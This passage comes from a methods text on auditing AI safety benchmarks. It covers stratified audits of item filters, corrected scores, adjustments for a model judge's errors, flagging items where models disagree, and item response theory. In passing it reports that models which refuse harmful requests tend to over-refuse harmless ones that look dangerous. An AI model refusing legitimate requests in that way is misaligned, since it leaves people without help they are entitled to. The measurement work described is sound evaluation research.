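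The results in ForesightSafety-SAGE may also reflect family advantage. A Claude model scored the candidate scenarios, and the two Claude agents in the test had the lowest unsafe rates, both below 10%. Five of the other agents were at around 50%, so the filter is very unlikely to explain the whole lead. But suppose half of the rejected scenarios were valid, and a Claude agent with an unsafe rate of 8% on the retained scenarios would have had a rate of 20% on the valid rejected ones. Its rate across all the valid scenarios would then be 11%, but the students' ratings of the 160 retained scenarios would be the same.

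## How to audit a filter and use disagreement

A builder can find out how far a filter has shifted a score by having people check both the items it rejected and the items it kept. The builder has to plan for this by saving the rejected items and the validators' votes until the audit.

### The steps of an audit

1. Save every candidate item with each validator's vote and reasons, and note the model version and prompt. Record a refusal or a missing answer as such, so that it doesn't pass for a vote against the item.
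2. Sort the candidates into groups, called strata, by how the validators voted: unanimous accepts, split votes and unanimous rejects. Separate the split votes that led to acceptance from those that led to rejection, and draw a random sample from each stratum.
3. Ask several people to judge each sampled item and choose a label for it, without showing them the models' votes, the intended label or one another's answers.
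4. Restore the valid rejects to the benchmark, and repair or remove the flawed accepts.
5. Run the target models on the restored items too, and report the results for each stratum as well as overall.

Split votes should make up a large share of the sample because models err more often on them, as the AURA-Eval check showed for judges. But a builder who sampled only split votes would miss any error that every validator made. Hiding the intended label from reviewers avoids a weakness of the ATBench audit, whose reviewers could see the labels they were checking.

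Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, and their check of their judge, GPT-5.4, shows why strata help. A random sample of 80 verdicts contained no errors. They then checked 120 verdicts from two groups where they expected errors, one where the judge had found no final answer in the response and one where its verdict differed from a simple text-matching rule's. Seven of the 120 were wrong. The two groups make up about a tenth of all verdicts, so the random sample would have included only eight or nine verdicts from them.

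The same check shows why an audit should report errors by stratum. Berriche and colleagues took 60 verdicts from each group, but one group contains 1,733 verdicts and the other 50,456. The seven errors would represent about 200 wrong verdicts if they all came from the smaller group, but about 5,900 if they all came from the larger one.

### Working out a corrected score

Suppose that a filter keeps 800 of 1,000 candidates, and that people check 100 of the kept items and 100 of the rejected ones.

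| | Candidates | Checked | Valid among those checked | Estimated valid in total | Target's safe rate on valid items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 800 | 100 | 95 | 760 | 90% |
| Rejected | 200 | 100 | 70 | 140 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | – | 900 | 83.8% |

The target behaves safely on about 684 of the 760 valid items that the filter kept and on 70 of the 140 valid items that it rejected. The corrected score is therefore 754 out of 900, or 83.8%. A builder who tested only the kept items would report 90%.

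Estimating how many candidates are valid requires weighting the strata, because the audit covered half of the rejects but only an eighth of the accepts. The correct estimate is 900 out of 1,000, higher than the 82.5% of checked items (165 of 200) that people found valid.

Weights also matter when the builder restores items. The audit identified 70 valid rejects, but about 70 more are among the 100 rejects that no one checked. If the builder restored only the known 70, counted each once, and removed all the flawed accepts, the score would be 86.6%, which corrects only about half of the error. The builder can instead either count each restored item twice or have people check the remaining rejects.

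Reporting the strata separately shows that the target is much less safe on the kind of item that validators reject, which readers can't see from the 83.8% alone. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) give similar advice about categories of risk in *When No Benchmark Exists*. They compared two models for use in Norway's public sector and found that which one was safer depended on the scenario category and how they measured risk. They recommend reporting the scores with their uncertainty and the judge used, instead of reducing the scores to a ranking.

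### How many items to check

With samples of this size, the estimate of 900 valid items has a 95% margin of error of about 34. If the safe rates come only from the 165 valid items that people checked, the corrected score has a margin of about 5 points, giving a range of 79% to 89%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the kept items, which have most of the weight in the score. The builder already has the target's responses to the 700 kept items that no one audited, and using those too could roughly halve the margin.

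The filter's effect on the score is more certain than the score itself. The filter dropped 15.6% of the valid items, and the two safe rates differ by 40 points, so it raised the score by $0.156 \times 40 = 6.2$ points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points. An audit of this size is therefore enough to show that the filter made the target look safer than it is.

An audit that finds no errors can still miss quite a few. Suppose people check 150 items and find no errors. If the true error rate were 2%, the probability of this result would be $0.98^{150}$, or about 5%, so the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 2%. When no errors are found, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked, so lowering it to 0.5% takes about 600 clean items.

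Two percent of a 10,000-item benchmark is 200 faulty items. They hardly matter if a target fails 30% of items, but they could account for every failure if it fails only 1%. The limit also applies only to the stratum that people sampled.

### Correcting a judge's errors

Even with sound items, a model judge scoring the responses can bias the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a correction from medical screening, where an imperfect test gives a wrong estimate of how many people are sick. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity, which here is the share of safe responses it marks as safe, and its specificity, the share of unsafe responses it marks as unsafe. The builder estimates both rates from a small set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

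If $\theta$ is the true safe rate, the share of responses that the judge marks as safe is

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

The first term counts the safe responses that it approves, and the second counts the unsafe ones that it approves by mistake. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

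Suppose the judge recognises 90% of safe responses and 70% of unsafe ones. If the target is safe 90% of the time, the judge marks $0.81 + 0.03$, or 84%, as safe, which is too low. The formula corrects this to $0.54/0.60$, or 90%. If the target is safe only half the time, the judge marks 60% as safe, which is too high. The uncorrected scores therefore make the difference between a safe and an unsafe model look smaller than it is.

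The correction can require many human labels. With this judge, and with 30% of the responses marked as safe, Lee and colleagues calculate that a 95% interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 human labels, even with unlimited judge verdicts. The builder could instead ignore the judge and have people grade 200 responses directly. If a judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses, their formulas imply that using it is more precise than direct grading only if its accuracy is above about 85% when half the responses are safe, or about 93% when nine tenths are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

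Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that builders also take a risk when they estimate a judge's error rates on one target model's responses and use them to correct another's results. The correction formula divides by a number that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, this number was 0.38 for one judge on answers from a Qwen model but only 0.09 for the same judge on answers from a Gemma model. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that safety judges' accuracy also varies with the model that wrote the response, so each target needs some human labels of its own.

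This kind of correction cannot recover the items that a filter removed, because it adjusts the judge's scores for existing responses and the removed items have no responses. Even if the judge were perfect, with a sensitivity and specificity of 1, the formula would leave the 90% in the audit example unchanged.

Builders can apply the same formula to validators, but only if they audit the rejects. In the example, the filter kept 760 of 900 valid items, a sensitivity of 84.4%, and rejected 60 of 100 flawed ones, a specificity of 60%. It accepted 80% of all candidates, so the formula gives $(0.8 + 0.6 - 1)/(0.844 + 0.6 - 1) = 0.9$, the correct share of valid candidates. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on how many valid and flawed items the filter rejected, which builders can't learn by auditing only the accepted items. Even with the correct share, builders don't know how the target would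 behave on the valid items the filter rejected.

### Combining human and model labels

Another way to use a few human labels together with many model labels starts from the human average and adjusts it for luck in which items people happened to check. This is called prediction-powered inference. Fiedler writes a refined version of it as

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}}).$$

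Here $\bar Y_{\text{cal}}$ is the safe rate that people found on the small labelled set, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the judge's rate on the same set, and $\hat p_{\text{test}}$ is the judge's rate on the full test.

Suppose people judge 80% of 200 responses safe. The judge model marks 84% of the same 200 as safe, but 87% of all 5,000 responses. The labelled responses therefore seem slightly less safe than the rest, and with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate rises from 80% to 83%. The builder calculates $\lambda$ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are almost unrelated to the human labels, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the human average. A poor judge therefore harms the estimate less than in the previous formula, as Fiedler's simulations confirm.

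This estimate requires a stronger assumption about the labelled set. It is biased if the set contains an unusual share of unsafe responses, perhaps because the builder picked interesting cases. Lee and colleagues show that their correction avoids this bias as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Labelling a random sample from each stratum solves the problem for either method. Lee and colleagues also suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups the judge may treat differently, such as short and long responses, and then averaging the corrected results.

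An audit of a filter can use the same idea. The validators have voted on all 1,000 candidates and people have judged 200 of them, so the builder can combine the votes with the human judgments to estimate more precisely how many candidates are valid. This works because the builder still has the full candidate pool.

### Disagreement as a way to find bad items

People can't check every item in a large benchmark, so it makes sense to start with the items on which models disagree with the label or with one another. Most tests of this approach come from outside safety. They show that it finds many bad items, but the share of good items it also flags varies widely.

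Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) had good results with this method in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They gave several leading models questions from fifteen older benchmarks, on skills such as arithmetic and reading, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected questions where only the answer key was wrong and removed those that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

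On 8 of the 14 benchmarks with scores from before and after the revision, bad labels and questions had caused more than half of the models' errors. On one set of arithmetic word problems, the average model made 18.8 errors before the revision and 4.3 after. But bad labels and questions caused only 5% of the errors on a set of high-school mathematics questions, and none on two logic tests whose questions came from a program. Labelling mistakes could likewise account for most of a low failure rate on a safety benchmark, or for hardly any of it.

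Vendrow and colleagues note that they would miss a bad question if every model gave the official answer. Their method is therefore good at finding faults that make models look worse than they are but poor at finding faults that make them look better, which are more dangerous in a safety benchmark.

Berriche and colleagues had many more false alarms. They flagged a question when at least half of the models that gave a readable answer chose the same answer, and that answer differed from the key. This rule flagged 1,140 of 48,662 questions. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the flagged questions against authoritative sources, such as official vulnerability databases.

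| Result of the check | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The key was wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| The key was right (false alarm) | 653 | 65.4% |
| The key and the models' answer were both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

Some of the wrong keys were plain mistakes. One question asks for the total length of a packet with 32 bytes of data and a 20-byte header, and the key gave 60 instead of 52. But deleting every flagged question would have removed more than two valid questions for each bad one, and the valid ones were all questions that many models fail. One benchmark, AthenaBench, had 795 flagged questions, almost a tenth of its total. A model that scored 60% and missed every flagged question would rise to about 66.5% if the builder deleted them.

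GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten tested models, so it may have shared some of the errors it was checking. Two people rechecked 50 of its decisions and upheld 46. Two of the other four were errors, and the reviewers could not resolve the remaining two from the evidence.

### Looking at the pattern of answers

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), from a Stanford University team, uses a subtler signal than majority disagreement. If a benchmark's average score captures a single underlying ability, a model that answers one question correctly should be more likely to answer any other correctly. The team calculates how strongly the answers to each question correlate with the answers to every other question, and averages these correlations. A negative average means that models weaker overall tend to do better on the question, which suggests that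 something is wrong with it.

For each of nine benchmarks, experts examined the 50 questions with the most suspicious patterns. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws.

The 84% and the cybersecurity audit's 23.8% measure different things. The 84% is the best of nine results and covers only the top of a ranked list, while the 23.8% covers every checked flag. Truong and colleagues counted ambiguous wording and grading faults as flaws, not only wrong answer keys. They had answers from 40 to 91 models per benchmark, compared with ten in the cybersecurity audit. Their method worked better with more models from more developers, and they recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

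The share of correct flags also depends on how many items are flawed. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid as graded, nearly all because of faults in the automatic grading. For one question, the grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". Checking these questions at random would therefore have found flaws about 30% of the time. A builder should compare the share of correct flags with this baseline, which a random sample from the audit provides.

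One of the authors of AIR-Bench, the safety benchmark among the nine, reviewed its flagged items. One item, written in Australian slang, was a prompt for a story about a South Asian "bird" who schemes her way up a technology company. It tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype. Models that understood "bird" as "woman" tended to fail, while models that wrote about birds did better.

The experts classed this item as ambiguous, which is reasonable because a model can be scored as safe for misunderstanding the request. But it is valid to test whether a model stays safe when a request is in slang. A builder could keep the item and score a response about birds as a misunderstanding instead of a safe answer.

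### Item response theory and unusual items

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods from human testing that describes both the test-taker and the item. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, in a study with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They give each model an ability $\theta$, and each item a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$. The probability that the model gives the response the benchmark rewards is

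$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Discrimination, $a$, controls how quickly that chance changes around that point. For a model one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 88% if $a$ is 2 but only 62% if $a$ is 0.5. An item with very low discrimination barely separates good models from bad ones, perhaps because its label is wrong or its wording is confusing.

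An item may also have low discrimination because it measures something different from the other items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single ability explained only 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks. Three abilities, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77.

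Truong and colleagues acknowledge that valid items can correlate negatively when a test measures several traits. This is a serious problem for any filter based on response patterns. Suppose a benchmark contains 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that look dangerous. Models that refuse often will tend to get the highest totals, because most items reward refusal, but they will also fail more of the harmless requests. Those 100 items will then correlate negatively with the total, even if every one is valid. Deleting them would make the test more consistent, but it would no longer penalise refusing too much. Calculating the statistics separately for harmful and harmless requests would avoid most of this problem.

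Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items that all models passed or all models failed, because those items contain no information about differences between models, which was the subject of the study. In a safety benchmark, though, an item that every model fails could be the most important finding or could have a wrong label, and only a person who reads the item can tell which.

The estimates can also be unstable, because there are far fewer models than people taking a typical exam. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured their discrimination again in the other. With ordinary fitting, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. When the researchers added assumptions that rule out extreme values, the items kept 68% and 76%. A single estimate from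 a few dozen models is therefore a reason to read an item but does not justify deleting it.

Some builders delete items automatically anyway. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) generates questions about data that change over time, such as heart signals and share prices, and permanently discards a question template if weaker models score higher on it than stronger ones. That may be reasonable for questions with a calculable answer, but more capable models aren't always safer. In a safety benchmark, the rule would discard a harmful request that only the stronger models understand well enough to fulfil, even though that request exposes a real danger.

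### Wrong labels, unclear wording and different values

Once people have looked at a disputed item, the right treatment depends on why they or the models disagreed.

| Cause | What happens when people judge the item | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | They agree with one another and reject the label | Correct the label and keep the item |
| Unclear wording | They imagine different situations, and agree once someone adds the missing detail | Rewrite the item and have new people judge it |
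| Different values | They imagine the same situation and still disagree | Keep the item, and report the split or apply a stated policy |

To tell these apart, the builder has to ask reviewers how they understood the item as well as how they would label it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to read the messages on someone else's tablet. Some reviewers may imagine a jealous partner and others a parent. If the builder adds that the tablet belongs to the user's 15-year-old child, these reviewers may now agree, which would mean the wording caused their disagreement. But some may still think that parents are entitled to look, while others think that a teenager has a right to privacy, and more detail won't settle that disagreement. If the original request had been about the user's own tablet and had been labeled "harmful", nearly everyone would reject the label.

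Vendrow and colleagues removed unclear questions because many had no simple fix. Someone building a safety benchmark should be more reluctant to remove them, since real users often write unclear requests and a sensible response may be to ask what they mean. The builder can make asking for clarification the correct answer if reviewers agree on it.

The correction formulas don't suit disagreement about values. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed way to resolve their differences, and note that otherwise the quantity to estimate may have to be a distribution of human judgments. If 60% of reviewers would let the chatbot help the parent, using the majority label means counting the other 40% as mistaken. The builder could instead report how often the target matches each group's view. If the benchmark tests compliance with a particular company's policy, reviewers can judge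 whether a response follows that policy, whether or not they approve of it.

Truong and colleagues warn that response statistics alone may miss cultural ambiguity. In a set of Thai exam questions, a native speaker found items whose answers depended on cultural norms, which outsiders often can't notice even with a translation. If most models learned from similar text, they may all favour the same culture's answer, and the item will look uncontroversial.

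### What human audits cost and miss

If three people each spend five minutes on each of 200 items, the audit takes 50 hours of reviewer time, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000 candidates. Items that involve long agent transcripts could take several times as long, and items on specialised subjects need expert reviewers. Truong and colleagues had two licensed medical professionals review the medical benchmarks and an expert in mathematics assessment review the mathematics ones.

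Models can save some of this time by explaining what might be wrong with an item before a person sees it. In a trial by Truong and colleagues on 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of those that OpenAI's o1 flagged as invalid were invalid. However, most of the faults were in the grading and easy to confirm. People who read a model's reasons first may also simply agree with them. It is safer to record the person's own judgment first, then show the model's reasons and let the person revise that judgment. The builder can then see how often people changed their judgments after reading the reasons, and whether the changes were mainly in one direction.

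People also miss errors. The human panels in Tang and Qu's grammar experiment missed about half of the bad labels. An expert guided by the answer patterns found 16 invalid GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues had not found in their revision, though some may have been grading faults, which the revision did not cover.

A builder can measure reviewers' errors by mixing in some items already known to be valid or flawed. Suppose the reviewers approve 97% of the valid items and 20% of the flawed ones. Applying Lee and colleagues' formula to the reviewers changes the estimated share of valid items from 95% to about 97% among items the filter accepted, and from 70% to about 65% among those it rejected. If the target's safe rates stay the same, the corrected score moves only from 83.8% to 84.3%. Reviewers can therefore make a fair number of mistakes without hiding a distortion as large as this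 one. Detecting a distortion of half a point would require much better reviewers and a larger sample.
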